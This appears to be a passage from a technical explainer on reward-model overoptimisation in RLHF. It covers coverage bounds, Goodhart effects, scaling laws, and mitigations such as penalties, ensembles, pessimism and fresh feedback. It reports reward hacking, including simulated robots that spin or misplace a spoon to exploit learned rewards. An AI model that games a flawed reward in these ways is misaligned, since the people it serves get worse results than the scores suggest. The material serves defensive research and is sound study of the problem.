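The *chi-squared divergence*, $\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(w-1)^2]$, also measures how far the policy has moved. It equals $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2] - 1$ because $w$ averages 1 over the data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, call $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ the coverage coefficient and describe it as an amplification factor.

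In the example, the RMS error is $\sqrt{0.001 \times 10^2} = 0.316$. The error is zero on every response but one, so the others can count as a single group. Best-of-1,000 raises the bad response's probability from 0.001 to 0.632, and the amplification factor is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.632^2}{0.001} + \frac{0.368^2}{0.999}} = 20.0.$$

The bound is $20 \times 0.316 = 6.32$, which matches the actual average error to two decimal places. Counting the other responses separately would loosen the bound to 6.8. Cauchy–Schwarz is exact when the policy makes each response more common in proportion to its error. Optimising a flawed reward comes close to doing this when the highest-scoring responses also have the largest errors.

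Making the mistake rarer doesn't make the policy safer once it has been optimised enough to produce that mistake. If a response has probability $p$ in the data, its contribution to the RMS error shrinks with $\sqrt p$, but the amplification factor grows with $1/\sqrt p$. A one-in-a-million response with the same 10-point error would almost never appear in the feedback, yet best-of-1,000,000 sampling would still pick it 63% of the time, at a KL divergence of 12.8 nats.

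*Coverage* therefore requires the data to contain the responses that the trained policy will produce, in reasonable proportion to how often it will produce them. Even a large dataset may not meet this requirement. If the policy produces a response that the data could never contain, the amplification factor is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

The factor also depends on the prompts. Tang and colleagues show that it is at most the product of two numbers, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy. If medical questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 10% of those in use, the number for the change in prompts is 1.35.

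For best-of-$n$ without tied scores, $1 + \chi^2$ is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$, so the average error can grow at most with the square root of $n$. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a similar result for regret and construct cases in which regret grows at that rate, apart from logarithmic factors. In these cases, the errors are on responses so rare that they appear only when $n$ is large.

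A developer can't simply calculate this bound before training, because the RMS error depends on the true reward. The bound is more useful for explaining why optimising two reward models with the same loss can give very different results.

### One comparison that decides the policy

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that more comparisons may not help if they are the wrong kind. In their example, the policy chooses one of four actions, and an action's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The true weights on the two features that matter are −1 and 0.1, which the developer must estimate as $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

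| Action | Features | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −0.9 | $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ |
| B | 1, 0 | −1 | $\theta_1$ |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.1 | $\theta_2$ |

The developer has $n$ comparisons. All but one are between A and B, which differ only in the second feature, so they measure $\theta_2$ accurately. The last, between B and C, is the only evidence about $\theta_1$. Under Bradley–Terry, the person prefers B to C 27% of the time, although C is better. When this happens, the fitted $\theta_1$ is positive and the learned reward puts A above D. A policy that takes the highest-scoring action then gets −0.9 instead of 0.1.

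Adding more comparisons between A and B doesn't fix this. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret stays at 0.1 or more for every $n > 1$. The loss on the data still improves as $n$ grows, because the misleading comparison makes up only $1/n$ of it. Shrinking the weights towards zero doesn't help a policy that picks the top score, because even a tiny positive $\theta_1$ puts A first.

*Pessimism* does help. The developer judges each policy by its lowest value under any set of weights reasonably compatible with the data, rather than by its value under the best-fitting weights. A's value depends on $\theta_1$, which remains very uncertain, so A gets a large deduction. D's value depends only on $\theta_2$, so its deduction shrinks as the data grow. In this example, the pessimistic policy's regret falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, with high probability.

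D never appears in the data, but the comparisons still cover it because A and B reveal the value of D's only feature. In a linear model, coverage therefore depends on which features people have compared, so a reward model can be right about responses nobody has labelled.

The guarantee requires known linear features, coverage of the best policy, a bounded reward, and people who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' bound includes an error that more data doesn't remove. They also note that their method may not be directly usable with a neural network. Their failure result is an existence proof, so it shows that the standard method can fail despite good coverage of the best policy, but not how often this happens.

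### When the error is ordinary noise

Errors do much less damage if they are small, symmetric and unrelated to the true reward. Suppose that $\hat r = r^* + z$, where the true reward $r^*$ and the noise $z$ are independent and normally distributed with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$. The correlation between the learned and true rewards is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_z^2}}.$$

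This one number determines both the pairwise accuracy and how much of the policy's apparent gain is real. For two random responses, the gap in true reward and the gap in learned reward also have correlation $\rho$. Geometrically, they behave like the shadows of one randomly pointing arrow on two lines that meet at an angle of $\arccos\rho$. The shadows have opposite signs for a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the arrow's directions, so

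$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}.$$

If a response scores $s$ points above average, its true reward is on average $\rho^2 s$ above average, and the rest of the difference comes from noise.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation $\rho$ | Real share of the gain, $\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 35% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |

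So at 75% accuracy, half the gain is real. Accuracy here means agreement with the true order of the responses, not with individual human labels, which are noisier.

Suppose that the true reward and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses then has a learned reward 4.58 points above average and a true reward 2.29 points above average. Selecting on the true reward would give 3.24. This reward model orders only 75% of pairs correctly, and its RMS error of 1 is three times that of the model in the rare-response example, which orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. Yet best-of-1,000 works well with this model and badly with the rare-response one, because the result depends on which responses have the errors.

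Gao and colleagues use this model to describe *regressional Goodhart*, the mildest form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They note that under this noise, the true reward should keep rising with the proxy, though more slowly. Their gold-reward curves eventually fell, so independent noise can't have been the only problem. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) calculates the relation between accuracy and the real share numerically, and its experiments include reward models that depart from that relation.

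### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed noise is safe partly because very large errors are so rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with a heavy-tailed error, a policy can get an arbitrarily high learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy in KL divergence.

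Their proof rests on a simple trade-off. Choose a threshold $t$, and let the policy give responses overrated by more than $t$ a total probability of $10/t$. These responses alone add at least 10 points to the average learned reward. The KL cost depends on how rare they were to begin with:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of the policy's responses above it | KL cost if errors exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ | KL cost if errors exceed $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$ |
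|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same 10-point gain approaches zero as the threshold rises. With the exponential tail, which counts as light, the gain requires about 10 nats whatever the threshold. At the higher threshold, a policy that exploits the heavy tail behaves like the reference policy more than 99.9% of the time, so its average true reward hardly improves. A KL penalty can't prevent this, because there is almost no divergence to penalise.

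Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the average true reward grow without limit.

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation remains useful when the true reward has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail grows heavier by comparison, optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful.

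Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model scores that were roughly normally distributed, which suggests a light tail. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by more than 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

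Independence is the less realistic assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one point of the average and are zero for all others. They average zero at every level of true reward, and no tail is heavy. But the highest scores still go almost entirely to middling responses with large errors, because responses good enough to score that high without error are even rarer. The researchers suspect that some dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall.

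### Robots that learned the wrong feature

The errors in these examples are built in. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how such errors can arise in training. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they generated behaviour by adding random actions to an expert policy, used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs, and fitted a reward model to these labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

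| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On every task, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one, so poor training of the policy doesn't explain the failures.

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The fast-moving states in the data happened to have slightly higher true rewards, so the reward model learned a small bonus for speed. This bonus changed few comparisons within the data. But the policy could move far faster than anything in the data, and at those speeds the bonus became the main source of reward. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the reward model learned to give higher reward for moving it further in that direction. The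 robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the reward model had misused a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. When the researchers hid the food particles from the reward model, the feeding policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping food on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the particles, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

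Held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had trained on less data. On the training data, the faulty rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from noise-free labels, but on the policy's behaviour they were further from it.

The experiments used small networks and computer-generated preferences, so the failure rates don't carry over to language models. A large pretrained model may also start with better features. But the same problem can arise outside robotics. Whenever two features occur together in the feedback, comparisons can't show which one people care about, and a policy may be able to produce one without the other.

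### When a low loss is enough

A low loss leads to a good policy if it ensures small errors in the scores, small errors in the scores ensure a small average error for the policy, and a small average error ensures low regret.

The first link is weak where one response is clearly better than the other. If two responses are equally good and the model puts one 5 points ahead, the mistake adds 1.81 to the loss on that pair. If one response is really 5 points better and the model puts it 10 points ahead, the same-sized mistake adds only 0.027, because both gaps predict that people will almost always prefer that response. The same effect appears in Zhu and colleagues' bound, which loosens exponentially as the range of rewards widens. A low loss is therefore most informative about responses of similar quality, and only to the extent that it is close to the irreducible loss.

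The second link is coverage. The easiest case is when there are few possible responses and all are common in the data. If each makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, the amplification factor can't exceed $1/\sqrt p$ for any policy. With ten equally common answers, the factor is at most 3.2, so an RMS error of 0.05 can't become an average error above 0.16. With open-ended text, the developer instead has to limit how far the policy moves. Under best-of-16 sampling, for example, the factor is only 2.9.

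For the last link, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest learned reward and $\pi^*$ the one with the highest true reward, under the same limits. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the learned reward,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e].$$

Regret is at most the amount by which the reward model overrates the trained policy plus the amount by which it underrates the best one. The developer doesn't know in advance which policy training will produce, so an ordinary guarantee requires data that cover every policy that could result. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) derives regret bounds that reflect this and shows that a pessimistic policy requires coverage of only the best policy, although pessimism is harder to implement. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) obtains a similar guarantee by adding a chi-squared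 penalty to direct training on preferences.

No method of choosing responses with an imperfect reward model can guarantee a good result without some coverage of the best policy. Huang and colleagues prove that for any such method, there are cases where the regret is at least a quarter of the RMS error times the amplification factor for a good comparison policy.

A high correlation can also be enough if the policy doesn't move too far. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the reference policy's responses, and measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in its own standard deviations. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the part of the learned reward that is uncorrelated with the true one gives

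$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{learned gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a training penalty based on a lower bound of this kind. In the rare-response example, the inequality guarantees that best-of-16 raises the true reward by at least 1.45 points, and the actual rise is 2.13. For best-of-1,000, it guarantees only that the true reward falls by at most 1.18 points, and the actual fall is 0.66.

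## Deciding how far to optimise

A learned reward's good fit to human comparisons guarantees less as the policy moves further from the responses people compared, so the developer has to decide when to stop optimising. The developer would need the true reward to identify the best stopping point. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which a gold reward stands in for the true one, optimising well past that point to look for patterns that developers could use without a gold reward.

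### The rise and fall of the gold reward

In the 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues marked whichever response had the higher gold reward as preferred, trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these labels, and optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. They measured the distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and found that two simple formulas described the gain in gold reward:

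$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method ($\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient in the RLHF objective). A larger $\alpha$ means a faster early gain, and a larger $\beta$ means the gain turns into a loss sooner. Under best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value of zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

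The best-of-$n$ formula, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, still held at $n = 60{,}000$, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of optimisation, where it has an infinite slope.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

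The researchers found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy reward, so a KL budget in nats that suits one method doesn't suit the other. Contrary to what many developers hope, adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It left the gold reward unchanged and raised the proxy reward, which widened the gap between them. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping the training would have. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

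### Overoptimisation in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it follows a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three related methods with different loss functions: DPO (logistic), IPO (squared) and SLiC (hinge). They tried seven values of the penalty coefficient for each model size and method, and GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against human-written ones.

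With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with a weak KL penalty often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but their best-of-$n$ formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well, so the data don't settle the curve's exact shape.

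Part of the cause is that the DPO loss doesn't determine how much probability goes to answers nobody compared. Suppose that one person prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C. If A and B start equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever they stay equally likely. It is therefore the same for a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B as for one that gives C 99.9% of the time and splits the remainder evenly. Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved probability onto unseen responses even in a small artificial task with a single comparison.

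### How much gain the comparisons can support

Neither set of curves shows how far to optimise with a given number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed an answer based on a deliberately simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards, and may move the policy at most $K$ nats from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The gain $\Delta$ is the average gold reward of the new policy minus $\mu$, and it satisfies

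$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Both limits follow from the fact that the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. A budget of $K$ nats allows roughly as much selection as taking the best of $e^K$ responses. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The smaller of $e^K$ and $2pM$ limits how well the policy can do.

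To prove the limit from $K$, take any positive number $t$ and any quantity $f$. A standard inequality says that the average of $f$ under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the base policy. Set $f$ to $t$ times the chosen response's reward above the mean. The base policy chooses without regard to reward, so this reward is an ordinary normal draw and the logarithm is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Therefore

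$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The inequality holds for every $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from $M$ uses the fact that the comparisons reveal nothing about a response that nobody compared. Its expected reward is still $\mu$, so choosing it gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of $Z$, which is the highest reward above the mean among the suitable responses that people did compare, or zero if none is above the mean. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

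$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \;\le\; 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \;\le\; (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

By Jensen's inequality, $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ is at most the left-hand side. Taking logarithms gives $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \log(1+2pM) + t^2\sigma^2/2$. This is the earlier inequality with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the same choice of $t$ finishes the proof. This half of the argument would hold even if the comparisons gave the exact reward of every response in them.

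Because of the logarithm, the maximum gain grows slowly with more data. With $p = 1$, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most $3.9\sigma$, and a million allow at most $5.4\sigma$. If only one response in a thousand suits a given prompt, a million comparisons allow at most $3.9\sigma$.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get reasonably close to the upper limit by comparing every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals their full ranking. A million comparisons can rank 1,414 responses, the best of which is on average $3.3\sigma$ above the mean. The upper limit assumes $2M$ useful responses, and this design has only $\sqrt{2M}$. But taking the square root of the number of responses only halves its logarithm, so for large budgets the two gains differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt 2$. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the upper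 limit is the same, and ranking responses by their share of wins still works once there are enough comparisons.

The law explains why the gain in gold reward stops growing, but not why the gold reward falls. The proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward given all the information in the comparisons. A developer who had that proxy could optimise it without limit and without reducing the gold reward on average. In experiments, the gold reward falls because the proxy is a fitted network that overrates some responses.

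### Testing the law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter chat model and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing $M$ by adding prompts with all 300 of their comparisons. They then applied each proxy to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts, using best-of-$n$ and exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses as the exact solution to the RLHF objective would. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward at any strength of optimisation, and they fitted the line $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to the results from ten values of $M$. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains.

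| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-$n$ | Exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Bradley–Terry noise | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Noiseless | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Bradley–Terry noise | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, which explained at most 57% and 80% of the variation, respectively, for the smallest proxy. It's less clear that the square root of the logarithm fits better than the plain logarithm. The square root fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but for the smallest proxy the two fit almost equally well, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fit very slightly better. The two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the experiment could hardly distinguish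 them.

A good fit here also confirms only part of the theory. The line has two free constants, so it tests how the gain grows with data but not the predicted size of the gain. The fits cover the height of the peak but not the KL divergence at which it occurs, which a developer needs to know to set a budget. The reward models also succeeded on prompts that were absent from the comparisons, which they could do only by generalising from one response to another. The theory assumes independent rewards and allows for such generalisation only crudely, through $p$, so the bound is not a strict limit on a real reward model.

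Aouad and colleagues used a synthetic gold reward and did not train a policy. Best-of-$n$ and tilting only choose among samples from the reference policy, but reinforcement learning can reach responses that 8,192 samples would never include. They list human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

### Setting a budget and stopping early

Following the law literally, by letting $K$ grow with $\log(pM)$, gives a very loose budget. With 100,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the upper limit stops rising at 12.2 nats, but the gain guaranteed by Aouad and colleagues' design stops rising at 6.1 nats. For best-of-$n$, these figures correspond to about 540,000 and 1,200 samples respectively. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, and a value below 1 reduces both figures.

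The law is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works. Doubling the comparisons raises the data limit by at most 0.7 nats, so a developer who has found a good stopping point with 50,000 comparisons shouldn't optimise much harder with 100,000.

To find the first stopping point, the developer can save copies of the policy at increasing KL divergences and have people compare each copy's responses with the reference policy's. Some of Rafailov and colleagues' policies peaked a quarter of the way through the data, so the developer needs to start saving copies early. Four hundred comparisons measure a win rate only to within about five percentage points, but the stopping point doesn't have to be exact. Under Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ formula, stopping at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence still achieves three-quarters of the possible gain. Stopping at 2.25 times the ideal achieves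 the same gain but with more exposure to the reward model's mistakes, so it's better to stop too early than too late.

Early stopping takes little extra work and works with any training method. But it can't improve the reward model, and it fails if the people judging the checkpoints miss the same flaws as the people who labelled the training data.

### Penalising chi-squared divergence

A different penalty can change which responses the policy favours at a given distance from the reference policy, as well as limit that distance. If the policy makes a response $w$ times as common as it was in the reference policy, the response counts towards the KL divergence in proportion to $\log w$ and towards the chi-squared divergence in proportion to $w - 1$. For a response that has become 1,000 times as common, $\log w$ is 6.9 and $w - 1$ is 999. Chi-squared therefore penalises the policy much more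 heavily for relying on responses that were very rare in the reference policy, where the reward model's largest errors can go undetected.

In the previous section's example, where one response in a thousand is overrated, the reference policy averages 2.50 in true reward. With the best coefficient for each, a KL penalty raises this to 3.38 and a chi-squared penalty raises it to 4.41. Best-of-31 does better than both, at 4.70. If the chi-squared penalty's coefficient is small enough, the policy gives only the overrated response.

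*Correlated Proxies* derives the strength of the penalty from the lower bound on true gain at the end of the previous section. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\hat r}$ is the standard deviation of the learned reward over the reference policy's responses and $\rho$ is its correlation with the true reward. A less accurate reward model therefore gets a stronger penalty. The researchers tested several penalties on RLHF, with a larger reward model as the true reward, and on simulated tasks such as giving insulin to a diabetic patient, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. For tasks with many steps, they also penalised changes in how often the policy reached each state, as well as changes in its choice of actions.

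| Penalty | True reward, RLHF | True reward, insulin task (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| None | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on states and actions | – | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | – | −47.6 |

For RLHF, either penalty prevented the collapse that happened without one. Chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, but results with the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27 across five runs, so this is weak evidence that a developer should switch. On the insulin task, the important choice was penalising states rather than actions. A slightly lower dose at each step is a small change in the policy's actions, but over time it can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In single-turn chat this distinction disappears, because the policy doesn't affect which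 prompt it gets. It could matter a great deal for agents that use tools over many steps.

These results use the coefficient that scored best on the true reward from a range of values, but a developer doesn't have the true reward. The formula for $\lambda$ has the same problem, because $\rho$ also depends on the true reward. The method guarantees an improvement over the reference policy only if training raises the lower bound above zero.

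### Using several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons often make different mistakes, so disagreement between them can be a sign of error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They tried combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

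Suppose the five models give a bad response scores of 10, 2, 2, 1 and 0, and all give a decent response 2.5. The bad response has the higher average, 3, because one model overrates it. Its lowest score is 0, and its average minus half the variance is −3.4, so both cautious rules choose the decent response.

The researchers followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, and also ran a version in which they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles raised the final gold reward above that of the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 70–75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but plain averaging did when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty with a coefficient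 of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined this with 25 reward models for each task and model size, made by pretraining five language models from scratch and fine-tuning each one five times. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of the same 16 responses more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more, including about responses that the others rated much lower.

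Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both worked better than single reward models. But optimising the policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and chat answers became formulaic. Every member had been trained on the same human comparisons, so varying the seeds couldn't remove a bias in the data.

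Adding a constant to every score for a prompt makes no difference to a single chat reward model, but it can make an ensemble useless. If one model scores two answers 1 and 3 and another scores them 13 and 11, an ensemble that takes the lowest score always uses the first model's, so the second model's disagreement has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

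Fine-tuning five copies of a reward model takes much less compute than pretraining five language models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that even fine-tuned ensembles need extra memory and compute, and explores ways to estimate uncertainty from a single model.

### Pessimistic selection

Best-of-$n$ has only one setting, the number of samples, so using fewer samples to guard against overrated responses also means missing good ones. Huang and colleagues avoid this trade-off with their method, inference-time pessimism, which needs no policy training and has a separate setting for caution, $\beta$.

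The method samples $N$ responses from the reference policy and gives each one a weight of $(\hat r - \lambda)/\beta$, where $\hat r$ is its score, or zero if its score is below $\lambda$. It sets the cut-off $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1, then picks a response at random with probability proportional to its weight. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and $\beta = 0.5$, the cut-off is 2.5 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The method therefore returns the top response 75% of the time and the second-best 25% of the time. In practice, it does the last step by accepting or rejecting samples one at a time, which has nearly the same effect. With many samples, this produces the same policy as training with a chi-squared penalty.

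In the example with one overrated response in a thousand, pessimistic selection with $\beta = 0.15$ returns that response about 4% of the time. Drawing still more samples doesn't increase that share, whereas it does with best-of-$n$. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right $\beta$, regret stays within a constant factor of the lowest that any method can guarantee, given the reward model's error and the reference policy's coverage of good responses. Best-of-$n$ can fail to meet this bound even with the best possible $n$.

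The experiments show more clearly that pessimistic selection protects against bad reward models than that it improves results with good ones. On school maths problems with 8,192 samples, best-of-$n$ with the weakest of four reward models made a small language model 5.6% less accurate than it was without selection. Pessimistic selection made it 0.9% more accurate, within the margin of error of no change. With the strongest reward model, best-of-$n$ raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimistic selection by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that best-of-$n$ is already close to ideal when an answer is simply right or wrong, as in all these tests.

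The right $\beta$ depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, which are both unknown. The researchers reported results for the $\beta$ that worked best, but a developer would have to tune $\beta$ on prompts with trusted labels. The method also draws many samples for every answer, which a trained policy doesn't need to do.

### Collecting fresh feedback during training

Penalties, ensembles and pessimism make better use of the comparisons the developer already has. New comparisons of the current policy's responses can correct the reward model where the policy has begun to exploit it. In the example with one overrated response, training with $\beta = 1$ in the RLHF objective raises the share of pairs that include that response from 0.2% to about two-thirds, so people soon expose the mistake when they compare the pairs.

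The agent that played endless volleys in Pong had a reward model trained only on early comparisons. Christiano and colleagues ran this test with computer-generated labels on simulated robots and Atari games, and concluded that feedback generally has to continue throughout training. They collected comparisons quickly at first, so that the agent had a usable reward from the start, and then more and more slowly. They also tried choosing the clips on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random.

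The agents in this experiment started with random behaviour and changed greatly during training, so early comparisons went out of date faster than they would for a chat model that already answers well. The experiment is good evidence that stale feedback can fail, but it does not show how often a language-model developer should refresh it.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If the developer splits the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

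$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k),$$

which is $\beta d \log k$ more than without the new feedback. Taken literally, four stages would let the policy go four times as far before the gold reward peaked, and would make the peak four times as high. That can't continue indefinitely, and the researchers expect the formula to fail when the stages become too short. It also assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage and that the distances simply add up, neither of which they tested.

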